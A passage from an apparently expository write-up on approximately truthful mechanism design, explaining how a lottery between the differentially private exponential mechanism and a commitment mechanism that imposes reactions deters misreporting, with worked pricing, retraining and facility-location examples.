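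The remedy works even when price 1 is already unlikely. A buyer who lies then seldom misses a purchase, but she also has little to gain, since her lie can remove only a small fraction of an already small probability. This argument depends on differential privacy. If the seller chose the best price for the reported values, a single lie could lower the probability of price 1 from 1 to 0. The buyer would then get the good at the lower price, and binding purchases would not deter her.

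The remedy fails when μ is very small compared with ε, because a high-value buyer loses very little by missing a purchase at price 1. With μ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, lying is better for her whenever the probability of price 1 is below about 0.6. If all 10,000 buyers have the high value and are honest, price 1 is almost certain and nobody gains by lying. If they all lie, price 0.5 is almost certain and nobody gains by becoming honest. The seller could therefore earn 1 per buyer or 0.5, depending on what the buyers expect of one another.

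Binding purchases work well here because a buyer who reports the low value changes F only for price 1, which is also the price at which the lie hurts her. In other problems, a lie may influence the choice between some alternatives but hurt the agent only if a different one is chosen.

In the close contest between clinic sites A and B, a resident who lives three quarters of the way from A to B gains about 0.00008 by claiming to live next door to B. Holding her to her report has no effect, because the city builds only one clinic and she would use it anyway. Suppose the city also considers a plan with two clinics, one at her door and one at B, and would require residents to use the one nearest their reported address. Under this plan, the lie would make her walk an extra eighth of the street's length. But if running two clinics is so expensive that F is 0.4 lower than for the other plans, the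 exponential mechanism picks this plan with a probability of about one in a billion. Her expected loss is then hundreds of thousands of times smaller than her gain.

Another approach is for the planner to verify the reports of a small number of agents. Leung and Lui show that this can make a mechanism exactly truthful, and they suggest using it for facts such as income, age or address. But a seller cannot verify what a good is worth to a buyer. A planner who cannot verify reports must sometimes choose an alternative that punishes lying, even when it does badly on F, and must do so often enough to outweigh the gain from lying.

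## Holding agents to their reports: the commitment mechanism

To punish lies, a planner needs some power over agents after choosing the alternative. The usual model of collective choice gives the planner none, because an agent's utility depends only on the types and the alternative. Nissim and colleagues add a stage in which agents respond to the alternative. First, every agent reports a type. The mechanism then chooses an alternative s and a set of permitted *reactions* for each agent. Finally, each agent i picks a reaction rᵢ from her set. Her utility uᵢ(t, s, rᵢ) lies between 0 and 1, where t is the list of everyone's true types.

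Many decisions have this form. Residents choose which of the new schools to use, buyers decide whether to buy at the seller's price, traders decide what to buy and sell at the prices a planner sets, and users pick routes through a road or communication network that an authority builds. An election is different, because voters have nothing left to choose once a candidate has won. In a draft from October 2010, Nissim and colleagues treat it as a case with a single reaction, though they add that voters might adapt their behaviour to the winner. The usual model is the special case in which every agent has only one reaction.

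A planner could instead treat the reactions as part of the alternative, so that each alternative specifies both the school sites and the school each resident attends. Nissim and colleagues mention this possibility but say that their analysis needs the distinction. One reason is that differential privacy would then stop a resident's report from deciding which school she may use. There would also be far more alternatives. With two schools and 100 residents, each pair of sites would become 2¹⁰⁰ alternatives.

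*Imposition* means that the planner restricts an agent to certain reactions, typically to the one that suits her reported type. The exponential mechanism is *non-imposing* because it leaves every reaction open. The October 2010 draft also describes imposition as a severe punishment for any agent whose reaction falls outside the permitted set, so it does not have to involve physical force.

How well imposition works depends on what the planner must know to find an agent's best reaction. An agent has *private reactions* if her best reaction to each alternative depends only on her own type. For example, a resident who wants a short walk uses the nearest school, wherever the other residents live. An agent has *private values* if, in addition, her utility from any given alternative and reaction depends only on her own type. If the resident also cares how far her friends walk, she still uses the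 nearest school, so her reactions are private, but her values are not, because her utility depends on her friends' addresses. In the general case, an agent has *interdependent values*, meaning that both her utility and her best reaction may depend on other agents' types, as with the flat owners who buy fire insurance.

### How the mechanism punishes a lie

In the commitment mechanism, the planner fixes a probability distribution P over the alternatives without looking at the reports, then draws an alternative s from P. For each agent, the planner works out which reaction to s would be best if the reports were true, and permits only that reaction.

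If reactions are private, an agent's report affects only the reaction that the planner imposes on her. An honest agent gets a reaction she would have chosen anyway, whichever alternative the planner draws, while one who lies may get a worse reaction. Pai and Roth describe the mechanism as essentially punishing only false reports.

An agent loses nothing by lying if the same reaction is best for both her true type and the type she reports, whichever alternative the planner draws. An alternative *separates* two types if no reaction to it is best for both. The method requires that some alternative separates every two possible types of an agent, which rules out problems such as elections.

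The *gap* γ measures how strongly the planner can punish lies. If agent i has type tᵢ and reports bᵢ, and the others have types t₋ᵢ, her lie costs her

c(s) = uᵢ(t, s, rᵢ(t, s)) − uᵢ(t, s, rᵢ((bᵢ, t₋ᵢ), s))

under alternative s, where rᵢ(t, s) is her best reaction to s when the types are t. For each possible lie, take the alternative that makes c(s) largest. The gap is the smallest of these costs over all agents, types and lies.

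Nissim and colleagues illustrate the gap with two facilities and three cities, A, B and C. Suppose A is 30 km from B, B is 40 km from C, and A is 50 km from C. A resident of A who claims to live in B loses most when the planner builds in A and B, because she must then travel 30 km to the facility in B. Every other lie adds at least 30 km of travel under its worst alternative, so the gap is 30 km, or 0.6 if we measure utility as a fraction of the longest distance.

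The planner must also draw the punishing alternatives often enough. The *separating probability* p̃ is the smallest probability that P gives to any alternative needed to tell two types apart. If the planner draws every alternative with equal probability, p̃ is 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of alternatives. A better choice of P can raise p̃. The example has six alternatives, but the three that put both facilities in the same city punish nobody. If the planner draws only from the other three, p̃ rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

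Every misreport then causes the agent an expected loss of at least p̃γ. The reports don't affect the draw, so the expected loss from a lie is the sum of P(s)·c(s) over all alternatives s. None of these terms is negative, because an honest agent gets her best reaction to every alternative. For at least one alternative, c(s) is at least γ and P(s) is at least p̃, so the sum is at least p̃γ. In the example, a false report adds at least 10 km to a resident's travel on average.

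The last step needs more care than Nissim and colleagues give it. They allow P to concentrate on any set of alternatives that separates every pair of types, but they calculate γ from all the alternatives. Suppose that residents live only at the two ends of a street of length 1, and that the planner always builds schools at 0.4 and 0.6. This alternative separates the two types, so p̃ is 1. γ is also 1, because schools at the two ends would make a liar walk the whole street. But under the alternative that the planner actually uses, a lie adds only 0.2 to the walk. The proof is correct if, for every lie, P includes an alternative under which that lie makes the agent worse off by at least γ, as a uniform draw always does.

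In the pricing example from the previous section, only price 1 separates the two types of buyer. At that price, a high-value buyer who lies loses μ and a low-value buyer who lies loses 0.5 − μ. With μ = 0.1, the gap is the smaller loss, 0.1. If the planner tosses a coin to choose the price, a buyer who lies loses at least 0.05 on average, which is 80 times the most a buyer could gain from a single lie under the exponential mechanism with ε = 0.01.

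Nissim and colleagues compare the commitment mechanism with drawing one agent at random and letting her choose the alternative. Agents also do best by reporting truthfully there, but a report matters only if its agent is drawn. The guaranteed loss from lying is therefore only γ/n, which approaches zero as the number of agents n grows. When the commitment mechanism draws an alternative uniformly from S, it guarantees a loss of at least γ/|S|, regardless of the number of agents.

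### Choosing retraining programmes

Nissim and colleagues illustrate imposition with a government that subsidises retraining during a depression. It can afford two of three programmes, say nursing, plumbing and bookkeeping, and each candidate joins whichever of the two she prefers. They assign values of 3, 2 and 1 to a candidate's first, second and third choices. Dividing by 3 gives utilities of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. An agent's type is one of the six possible rankings of the programmes, an alternative is one of the three possible pairs, and a reaction is the programme she joins.

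They say that a government that picks the pair with the highest overall grade invites manipulation, because a candidate may move her second choice down to third to help her first. This is true if the government adds up the grades each programme receives and funds the top two. Suppose bookkeeping is well ahead and a coin toss will decide between nursing and plumbing, which are tied. A candidate who ranks nursing first and plumbing second can put nursing ahead by claiming to like plumbing least, which raises her expected utility from 5/6 to 1.

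But lying does not help if the government maximises the candidates' average utility after they have joined a programme. Since only one programme is left out, everyone gets her first or second choice, and the best pair excludes the programme with the fewest first choices. A candidate whose favourite is excluded cannot get it included by moving it down her list. The commitment mechanism is the same in both cases, because γ and p̃ do not depend on the planner's objective.

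Any two different rankings disagree about the order of at least one pair of programmes. If the government funds that pair and holds the candidate to her false ranking, she ends up in the programme she likes less. She loses at least 1/3, and exactly 1/3 if the two programmes are next to each other in her true ranking. A candidate who swaps only two such programmes loses nothing under the other pairs, so γ = 1/3.

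If the government draws each of the three pairs with equal probability, p̃ is 1/3 and lying lowers a candidate's expected utility by at least 1/9. The table shows the results for a candidate who truly ranks nursing first, plumbing second and bookkeeping third.

| Reported ranking | Utility if nursing and plumbing are funded | Nursing and bookkeeping | Plumbing and bookkeeping | Expected utility |
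|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, plumbing, bookkeeping (true) | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Plumbing, nursing, bookkeeping | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| Nursing, bookkeeping, plumbing | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| Plumbing, bookkeeping, nursing | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Bookkeeping, nursing, plumbing | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Bookkeeping, plumbing, nursing | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

Drawing each pair of programmes with probability 1/3 maximizes the guaranteed expected loss from lying. Each pair is adjacent in somebody's ranking, and a candidate who swaps that pair loses only when the government draws it. If the government made one pair more likely than 1/3, another would become less likely, and a candidate who swapped the less likely pair would lose less in expectation.

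A random draw, however, ignores what the candidates want. If everyone ranks nursing first, the government leaves it out one time in three, and average utility falls from 1 to 8/9. The loss can be much larger in other problems, such as choosing school sites. The planner should therefore run the commitment mechanism only with a small probability and otherwise use the exponential mechanism.

### When the planner needs other agents' reports

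With private reactions, truthful reporting is strictly dominant in the commitment mechanism. The planner determines an agent's best reaction from her own report alone, so other agents cannot distort it by lying. This holds even if her utility depends on the others' types, because their lies do not change those types.

If reactions are not private, the planner has to combine several reports to find one agent's best reaction. Suppose two flat owners share a building and each checks a different part for fire risks. An insurance policy is worth 0.2 to each owner if neither finds a fault, 0.5 if one does and 0.8 if both do. The planner draws a price of 0.35 or 0.65 with equal probability, and makes each owner buy if the two reports imply that the policy is worth more than the price.

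Suppose an owner found no fault but her neighbour found one, so the policy is worth 0.5 to her. If both are honest, she buys at 0.35 and not at 0.65, as she wants. If she falsely reports a fault, the planner concludes that the policy is worth 0.8 and makes her buy at 0.65 as well, at a loss of 0.15. The lie costs her 0.075 on average, which is exactly the guaranteed minimum, since the gap is 0.15 and p̃ is 1/2.

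But suppose the neighbour hides the fault he found. If she is honest, the planner concludes the policy is worth only 0.2 and does not let her buy at 0.35, where she would have gained 0.15. If she reports a fault she did not find, the two lies cancel out, so she buys at 0.35 and not at 0.65. Her expected utility is then 0.075 higher than if she had been honest.

Reporting truthfully is therefore best for her if her neighbour is honest, whatever either of them found, but not always if he lies. This makes truth-telling an ex-post Nash equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. The proof of the p̃γ bound still works as long as the other agents are honest, because the planner then finds an agent's true best reaction whenever she is honest too.

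Agents who choose their own reactions face the same difficulty. In the October 2010 draft, Nissim and colleagues explain that agents interpret one another's reports by assuming that everyone followed the expected strategy. If one agent departs from it, the others may miscalculate their best reactions.

### Is imposition reasonable?

Pai and Roth call this model "slightly non-standard" because it lets the planner restrict what agents do after the decision. Nissim and colleagues reply that much of mechanism design already implicitly assumes such a power. A mechanism that can leave an agent worse off than if she had not taken part forces her to participate, since she might prefer to walk away once she knows the result. Models with payments also assume that people must pay what they owe, such as taxes or winning bids in auctions. Roth adds the example of a city that could admit residents only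 to the school nearest their reported addresses.

These comparisons show that imposition is common, but it is usually easier to refuse people something than to make them accept it. A government can refuse a candidate a place on the nursing course, but it may not be able to make her attend the bookkeeping course. Suppose that she can stay at home instead, with a utility of 1/2. If she swaps her second and third choices in her report, the most she can lose is now 1/6, because she would rather stay at home than take her third choice. The gap therefore falls to 1/6, and the guaranteed loss from a lie falls from 1/9 to 1/18. Truth is still strictly dominant, but the planner has a weaker punishment.

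A mechanism can sometimes hold agents to their reports by refusal alone. In the pricing example, a seller may be unable to make people buy, but can refuse to sell at price 1 to anyone who reported the low value. This punishes the only lie buyers are tempted to tell under the exponential mechanism.

A harder case is an agent whose circumstances change. A resident may honestly report her address and then move before the schools open. The planner would hold her to the old address, although she never lied. The model excludes this case by assuming that types stay the same between the report and the reaction.

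Imposition can also reveal what agents reported. Leung and Lui point out that the reaction stage may prevent the mechanism from protecting agents' privacy. For example, anyone who knows which school a resident must use can infer roughly where she said she lived.

Nissim and colleagues note that Dimitris Fotakis and Christos Tzamos later used imposition to improve earlier mechanisms for placing facilities, but that their versions always impose reactions. Nissim and colleagues' planner imposes reactions only when it runs the commitment mechanism, which happens less often as the population grows.

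## The lottery between the two mechanisms and its guarantee

The exponential mechanism usually picks a good alternative, but agents can gain slightly by lying. Nissim and colleagues therefore combine it in a lottery with the commitment mechanism, which makes agents worse off whenever they lie but does not take the planner's objective into account. Each agent reports a type once, and the planner uses these reports to run the exponential mechanism with probability 1 − q or the commitment mechanism with probability q.

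Agents must report before they learn which mechanism the planner will run, because they would have no punishment to fear if they knew it would be the exponential mechanism. But they may know q. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, use the same kind of lottery for repeated decisions and let agents see its probabilities before they report. The planner must also run whichever mechanism the lottery selects. When it selects the commitment mechanism, the planner would rather pick the best alternative for the reports, and if agents expect the planner to do so, they have no reason to fear the punishment.

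### When truth is the best report

An agent who lies gains less than 2ε on average under the exponential mechanism and loses at least p̃γ on average under the commitment mechanism. In the lottery, a lie therefore changes her expected utility by less than

(1 − q)·2ε − q·p̃γ.

This is negative if q·p̃γ ≥ 2ε, the condition Nissim and colleagues use. If reactions are private, both bounds hold whatever the other agents report, so the lottery is strictly truthful. If reactions are not private, the bound p̃γ holds only when the others are honest, so truth-telling is an ex-post Nash equilibrium.

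The condition is stricter than necessary because it omits the factor 1 − q and uses 2ε where ε is enough. Roth keeps the factor and uses ε, so in our notation the smallest q that works is ε/(p̃γ + ε), which is about half of 2ε/(p̃γ) when ε is small. With p̃γ = 1/9 and ε = 0.001, q falls from 0.018 to 0.009.

### How much the planner loses

Suppose that all agents are honest. If the planner runs the commitment mechanism, the loss is at most 1, because F lies between 0 and 1. If the planner runs the exponential mechanism, the expected loss is at most (4d/nε)·ln(nε|S|/2d). With q = 2ε/(p̃γ), the smallest value that Nissim and colleagues' condition allows, the total expected loss is at most

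2ε/(p̃γ) + (4d/nε)·ln(nε|S|/2d).

Increasing ε raises the first term, because the planner must punish more often, but lowers the second, because the exponential mechanism becomes more accurate. Both terms are losses in F, so the planner can choose the ε that makes their sum small.

The ε inside the logarithm makes the sum awkward to minimise. Nissim and colleagues replace it with p̃γ, which is larger than ε in a big enough population and so can only raise the bound. Write L for ln(np̃γ|S|/2d). They then choose

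ε = √(p̃γdL/n) and q = 2ε/(p̃γ) = 2√(dL/(p̃γn)).

The first term becomes 2√(dL/(p̃γn)) and the second becomes 4√(dL/(p̃γn)), so the expected loss is at most

6√(d/(p̃γn))·√(ln(np̃γ|S|/2d)).

A mechanism *β-implements* F if, when agents play according to the stated solution concept, the expected value of F is within β of its maximum for every vector of types. The paper's main theorem is that the lottery β-implements F with β equal to the expression above, in strictly dominant strategies if reactions are private and in ex-post Nash equilibrium otherwise. If d, γ, p̃ and |S| stay fixed as the population grows, the loss is of order √(ln n/n). The planner needs no assumption about how types are distributed.

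The planner can improve this bound by multiplying ε by √2 and adjusting q to match, which makes the two terms equal and lowers the constant from 6 to about 5.7.

The theorem holds for populations larger than n₀, the smallest integer that satisfies

n₀ ≥ (8d/p̃γ)·ln(p̃γ|S|/2d), n₀ ≥ 4e²d/(p̃γ|S|) and n₀/ln n₀ > 8d/(p̃γ).

Above this size, q is less than 1, ε is less than p̃γ, and n is large enough for the bound on the exponential mechanism's loss to apply. The lottery is then well defined and the proof works, but the resulting bound on the lottery's loss may still be too large to be useful.

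### The retraining example with numbers

In the retraining example, the government funds two of three programmes. If the commitment mechanism draws each pair with equal probability, γ and p̃ are both 1/3. Suppose the government wants to fund the programmes with the highest grades, an aim that can reward lying. Let F be the candidates' average utility for the two funded programmes, counting both equally. One candidate's report changes F by at most 1/(3n) for a given pair, so we can safely use d = 1. The logarithm L is then ln(n/6).

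The minimum population n₀ is 438. Just above it, the theorem bounds the loss by about 1.8, which is meaningless because F never exceeds 1. No pair can be more than 1/3 worse than the best, so the bound is uninformative until there are about 24,000 candidates.

| Candidates | ε | q | Loss guaranteed by the theorem | Loss after a closer calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0091 | 0.163 | 0.49 | 0.048 |
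| 100,000 | 0.0033 | 0.059 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.0053 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.0017 |

The last column is also an upper limit for every vector of types, for the same lottery with the same ε and q. The theorem's proof counts a loss of 1 whenever the planner runs the commitment mechanism, but here the government loses at most 1/6 on average, because a random pair has an average F of 2/3 and no pair has an F above 5/6. For the exponential mechanism, the column uses the bound (2d/nε)·ln|S|, which is tighter than McSherry and Talwar's.

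The punishment is also much stronger than it needs to be. In the earlier case, nursing and plumbing are tied, and a candidate helps nursing by claiming to like plumbing least. With 100,000 candidates, her lie raises the exponential mechanism's probability of funding nursing from 50 per cent to about 50.007 per cent, which is worth about 0.00002 to her. Under the commitment mechanism, she loses 1/9 on average by lying. The government runs that mechanism with probability 0.059, so her expected loss is about 0.0066, roughly 300 times her gain.

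Nissim and colleagues remark that, with enough candidates, the government is almost certain to fund the best pair, which is true if that pair leads by a fixed margin. If two pairs are almost tied, the government may well fund the slightly worse one, but it loses almost nothing.

A weaker punishment raises the bound on the loss only moderately. If candidates can stay at home with a utility of 1/2, the gap falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and for 100,000 candidates the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.24 instead of 0.18.

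### Can the loss be smaller?

Roth states the guarantee more simply. If one agent can change F by at most 1/n, and the commitment mechanism draws alternatives uniformly, the loss is of order

√(|S|·log|S|/(γn)).

The ln n is gone because Roth uses an error for the exponential mechanism that is proportional to ln|S|/(nε). We can work out the constant from the bounds already given. With Roth's smaller q, the expected loss is at most ε/(p̃γ) + (2d/nε)·ln|S|. This is smallest when ε = √(2p̃γd·ln|S|/n), where it equals

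2√(2d·ln|S|/(p̃γn)).

Roth's q is always below 1, so this version needs no minimum population. With 100,000 candidates for retraining, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.028, compared with 0.18 in the original theorem. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the government needs about 7,900 candidates instead of about 356,000.

Neither Nissim and colleagues nor Roth gives a lower bound on the loss, but a result about auctions provides one. *Optimal Bi-Valued Auctions* (2011) proves that if n buyers each bid 1 or h, any truthful auction, even a randomized one, falls short of the revenue from the best single price by an amount of order √(hn) for some sets of bids. For a fixed h, the loss per buyer is of order 1/√n.

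The same argument works for a problem that satisfies the conditions of Nissim and colleagues' theorem. Suppose each buyer values a digital good at 0.5 or 1, the seller can charge 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and indifferent buyers buy. A price of 0.75 separates the two types, because a buyer with value 1 gains 0.25 by buying and a buyer with value 0.5 would lose 0.25.

If each buyer's value for the good is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, a truthful mechanism that never charges an honest buyer more than her value earns at most 0.5 per buyer on average. With the other buyers' reports fixed, let x be the probability that a buyer who reports 0.5 gets the good. A buyer with value 0.5 pays at most 0.5x on average. A buyer with value 1 could also report 0.5, which would give her an expected gain of at least 0.5x. Reporting 1 must give her at least as much, so she pays at most 1 − 0.5x on average. The average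 of these two bounds is 0.5.

A seller who knows the values can do better with a single price by charging 1 whenever more than half of the buyers have the high value. If k of the n buyers have it, the best single price earns the larger of 0.5 and k/n per buyer. When each value is an independent coin toss, this averages about 0.5 + 0.2/√n, so any truthful mechanism of this kind must lose at least about 0.2/√n for some vector of types.

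If the commitment mechanism always charges 0.75, then p̃γ is 0.25 and the formula above limits the lottery's loss to about 5.9/√n. No general method that never makes honest agents react against their own interest can improve on the 1/√n rate by more than a constant factor. The rate Nissim and colleagues state is larger than 1/√n by a factor of order √(ln n).

In some problems a planner can do much better. In the earlier pricing example, buyers value the good at 0.5 + μ or 1 + μ and the prices are 0.5 and 1. With μ = 0.1 and binding purchases, honesty is strictly dominant under the exponential mechanism alone if ε = 0.3. The seller does not have to lower ε as the market grows, so the loss is at most about 5/n.

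### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Roth explains that the lottery does not contradict impossibility theorems such as Gibbard and Satterthwaite's because it maximises the objective only approximately.

Gibbard's later theorem also covers random rules. For some objectives, such as giving as many voters as possible their first choice, it rules out good approximations no matter how large the population is.

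The lottery also relies on the planner's ability to restrict how agents react. In an election, voters have only one reaction, so no alternative separates two types and γ is 0. The condition q·p̃γ ≥ 2ε then fails for every positive ε, however likely the commitment mechanism is to be chosen.

Gibbard's theorems do not cover reactions, even if we treat each combination of school sites and assigned schools as a separate outcome. The theorems assume that agents may rank the outcomes in any order. But a resident who wants a short walk always prefers the nearer of two schools and does not care which schools other residents attend, so most rankings of these outcomes are impossible.

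### Why punishment alone is not enough

The pricing example with values 0.5 + μ and 1 + μ shows that differential privacy alone can leave every agent with a reason to lie. Nissim and colleagues show with another pricing example that imposition alone can fail too. Each of n buyers values a digital good at 1/n or 1 + μ, with μ below 0.5, and the seller can charge 1/n or 1. A price of 1/n earns 1/n per buyer if everyone buys, and a price of 1 earns k/n per buyer if k buyers have the high value. So if even one buyer has the high value, the higher price earns at least as much.

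Suppose the seller runs the commitment mechanism with a small probability q and otherwise charges the best price for the reported values, choosing 1 in a tie. If everyone reports 1/n, the seller charges 1/n, and a high-value buyer keeps almost 1 + μ. If she alone reports honestly, the price rises to 1 and she keeps only μ. She therefore gains almost 1 by also reporting 1/n.

The commitment mechanism cannot offset such a large gain if it is rarely run. If it draws each price with probability 1/2, a high-value buyer who lies loses μ when the price is 1, or μ/2 on average. With μ = 0.1 the average loss is 0.05, so the seller would have to run the commitment mechanism about 95 per cent of the time. When q is small, it is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to report 1/n. Even if all the buyers have the high value, the seller then earns at most 1/n per buyer instead of nearly 1.

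Nissim and colleagues point out that the bad equilibrium survives even if the seller always imposes the reaction that suits each report. A buyer who reports the high value would then have to buy at a price of 1, which still gives her a utility of only μ.

Honest reporting can also be an equilibrium. If at least one other buyer reports the high value, the price is 1 whatever a given buyer reports, and the risk of punishment makes honesty her best choice. But the seller cannot choose which of the two equilibria the buyers play.

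The exponential mechanism removes the bad equilibrium because one report can no longer make the price jump. A single report changes the probability of price 1 by less than ε/8, so a buyer gains less than ε/8 by lying. If the seller sets q·p̃γ = 2ε, a buyer who lies loses 16 times that bound through the commitment mechanism. With a million buyers and μ = 0.1, the theorem's formulas give ε ≈ 0.0007 and q ≈ 0.029. If all buyers have the high value, the seller then earns about 0.985 per buyer.

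### When there is more than one equilibrium

If reactions are private, honest reporting is strictly better than any lie, whatever the others do, so it is the only equilibrium. If an agent's best reaction depends on the others' types, the theorem guarantees only that honest reporting is one equilibrium and that F is close to its maximum there. Nissim and colleagues' definition of implementation in ex-post Nash equilibrium requires only this.

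Other equilibria can be much worse. Suppose residents live in pairs, and each is either a morning person or an evening person. The city will open a swimming pool in either the mornings or the evenings, and wants to suit as many residents as possible. Each resident then buys either a shared pass, which is better for flatmates of the same kind, or a single pass, which is better for flatmates who differ.

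If everyone reports the opposite of the truth, the city still learns which flatmates are alike, so the commitment mechanism gives every resident the right pass. If the city runs the exponential mechanism, residents can work out their flatmates' types from the published reports, because they know that everyone lied. A resident who told the truth while everyone else lied would get the wrong pass under the commitment mechanism, and could gain less than 2ε by influencing the opening hours. Everyone lying is therefore an ex-post Nash equilibrium for the same reason as everyone telling the truth. In that equilibrium, if 80 per cent of the residents are morning people, the city will almost always open the pool in the evenings.

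### Replacing the exponential mechanism

Nissim and colleagues note that any mechanism in which truth is approximately dominant could take the exponential mechanism's place. Suppose that no agent can gain more than η by lying to some mechanism, whatever the others report, and that its expected F is within α of the maximum when everyone is honest. If reactions are private and the planner runs the commitment mechanism with probability q = η/(p̃γ), which must be below 1, the lottery is strictly truthful and loses at most

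η/(p̃γ) + α.

The replacement does not have to be differentially private, since the argument uses only the limit on what a liar can gain. Huh and Kandasamy's replacement is a learning algorithm that uses earlier reports to choose a mechanism in each round.

A planner who knows the agents' utilities can also keep the exponential mechanism and calculate a smaller η. In the example with values 1/n and 1 + μ, a buyer gains less than ε/8 by lying, so the seller can use η = ε/8 instead of 2ε. With a million buyers and the same ε, this lowers q from 0.029 to about 0.0018. If all the buyers have the high value, the seller's expected loss falls from about 0.015 to about 0.001 per buyer.

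## Pricing a digital good and locating facilities on a grid

Applying the theorem's bound on the planner's loss to a problem mostly means finding d, γ, p̃ and the number of alternatives. Nissim and colleagues do this for a seller who sets one price for a digital good and for a city that chooses sites for several facilities. Other researchers have designed mechanisms for each of these problems, so we can see how much worse a planner does with the general mechanism.

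### Buyers who share a risk

The seller faces N groups of D buyers, and each buyer wants one copy of the good. Each buyer's type is a private signal. Her value for the good lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the signals of everyone in her group. A higher signal for any member raises the good's value to everyone in the group. For example, the buyers could be flat owners buying fire insurance, with one group per building. The seller chooses a price from 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, and each buyer then decides whether to buy. The objective F is the average revenue per buyer.

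F is D-sensitive because a change in one signal affects the decisions of at most the D buyers in that group. Each decision adds at most 1 to a total that the seller divides by n = ND, so F changes by at most D/n at any fixed price.

To find the gap, suppose that changing one signal raises a buyer's value from v to v′. Nissim and colleagues assume a grid fine enough to contain a price p that is above v and more than 2/m below v′. If the buyer's true value is v′ and her lie makes it look like v, the commitment mechanism does not sell to her at price p, and she loses more than 2/m. If her true value is v and her lie makes it look like v′, the mechanism makes her buy at p + 2/m, and she also loses more than 2/m. Nissim and colleagues' own argument uses the highest price at which a buyer would still buy. It does not quite work, because her value may be only just above that price, but their gap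 of 1/m still holds.

If the commitment mechanism draws each price with equal probability, p̃ is 1/(m + 1) and the theorem bounds the loss by

6√(m(m + 1)/N) · √(ln(N/2m)).

D has cancelled out. Larger groups bring more buyers, but each signal then affects more of them, so only the number of groups matters.

In the insurance example, a policy is worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 to each of two owners, depending on how many of them found a fault. With prices in steps of 0.05, m is 20. For a million buildings the bound is 0.39, nearly half of the 0.8 that any price can earn at most.

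Much of this comes from underestimating the punishment for lying. The formula assumes that a lie costs an owner only 1/420, or about 0.002. But every price from 0.25 to 0.45 punishes an owner who makes a value of 0.5 look like 0.2, or the reverse, so her average loss under the uniform draw is at least 0.036. If the seller instead uses the earlier coin toss between 0.35 and 0.65, a lie costs at least 0.075. The theorem's bound then falls to 0.08, and the sharper version with Roth's q falls to 0.018.

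### Learning the price from other buyers

If each buyer's value depends only on her own type, the seller has a simpler option. *Reducing Mechanism Design to Algorithm Design via Machine Learning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2007) analyses an auction that randomly splits the bidders into two halves, finds the best price for each half, and offers that price to the other half. A bidder's report never affects the price she is offered, so honesty is a dominant strategy. With many bidders, the two halves are similar, so a good price for one is also good for the other.

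Offering each bidder the price that would earn the most from the others can fail badly. Suppose half the bidders value the good at 1 and half at 2, so offering everyone either price would earn the same total. A low-value bidder is offered 2, because that price earns the most from the others, and she does not buy. A high-value bidder is offered 1 for the same reason, and she pays only 1. The auction earns half of what either single price would have earned.

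Balcan and colleagues' general theorem covers a seller who chooses among a finite number of prices g and can earn at most h from any bidder. With probability at least 1 − δ, the auction earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the revenue from the best single price, provided that this revenue is at least

(18h/ε²) · ln(2g/δ).

Here ε is the fraction of the best revenue lost. Suppose there are a million buyers with private values, 21 possible prices between 0 and 1, and a best price that earns 0.5 per buyer. With probability 99 per cent, the auction earns within 1.7 per cent of the best revenue, a loss of less than 0.01 per buyer. For the same market, the general method's theorem allows a loss of up to 0.39 per buyer, and the sharper version allows up to 0.10.

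Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that auctions designed for private values do better, and give the loss of those auctions as O(1/√n) without a grid. In Balcan and colleagues' own bound without a grid, on the order of (h/ε²)·log(1/ε) bidders are enough, which implies a loss of order √(ln n/n), the same rate as in the general theorem. On a fixed grid, their bound has no ln n. The larger difference is in how the loss depends on the grid, since it grows roughly in proportion to m in the general theorem but only with √(ln m) in theirs.

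### What the general method adds

When buyers' values depend on one another's signals, the general method has the advantage that it works without modification, while the sampling auction does not. If two neighbours fall into different halves of the sampling auction, one owner's signal changes her neighbour's apparent value, which helps determine the first owner's own price. A seller who knows the groups can fix this by assigning whole buildings to one half or the other. No owner can then affect her own price, so honesty is an ex-post Nash equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues' theorem applies with buildings in place of bidders. With a million buildings and a best revenue of 0.5 per buyer, the seller is again within 1.7 per cent of the best revenue.

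The lottery also charges everyone the same price, whereas the sampling auction may charge two. Balcan and colleagues cite a proof by Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline that no truthful auction can nearly maximise profit while offering all bidders one price. Their definition of truthfulness requires honesty to be best whatever the auction's random choices. A bidder's price therefore cannot depend on her own bid, so a price common to all bidders could hardly depend on any bid. The lottery avoids this restriction because honesty needs to be best only on average over its random draws. A seller whose customers would resent paying different prices for the same thing may accept some loss of revenue to charge a single price.

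Nissim and colleagues also extend the method to a seller who prices several digital goods individually and lets buyers choose a bundle. The method applies because any two types of buyer would choose differently under some list of prices. But for private values, the sampling auction already handled this case. Balcan and Blum, in *Mechanism Design, Machine Learning, and Pricing Problems*, say that the number of bidders needed grows in proportion to the number of goods. The full paper proves this, up to logarithmic factors, when prices are whole numbers of pennies or when each buyer wants only one item or one particular bundle. For other preferences and prices, it proves quadratic growth.

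The general method scales much worse if the planner draws the price list uniformly. With three goods and 21 possible prices for each, there are 9,261 lists. If the gap is still 1/20, even the sharper bound is above 1 for a million buyers.

### Two ways to punish a false address

In the facility problem, n residents live on a street of length 1, at the points 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. The city places K schools at points on the same grid and wants to minimise the average walk. A resident's utility is 1 minus the distance to the school she uses, so it lies between 0 and 1. The objective F is the average utility, which is 1-sensitive. Reactions are private, so the lottery makes honest reporting strictly dominant.

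A resident who claims to live at the next grid point loses 1/m if the city builds schools at both points and sends her to the one at her reported address. No placement makes her lose more from this lie, so the gap γ is 1/m. This requires at least two schools, which Nissim and colleagues do not mention. With one school, everyone must use it whatever address they report, so γ is 0.

Their first commitment mechanism draws uniformly from all (m + 1)^K placements, which gives the bound

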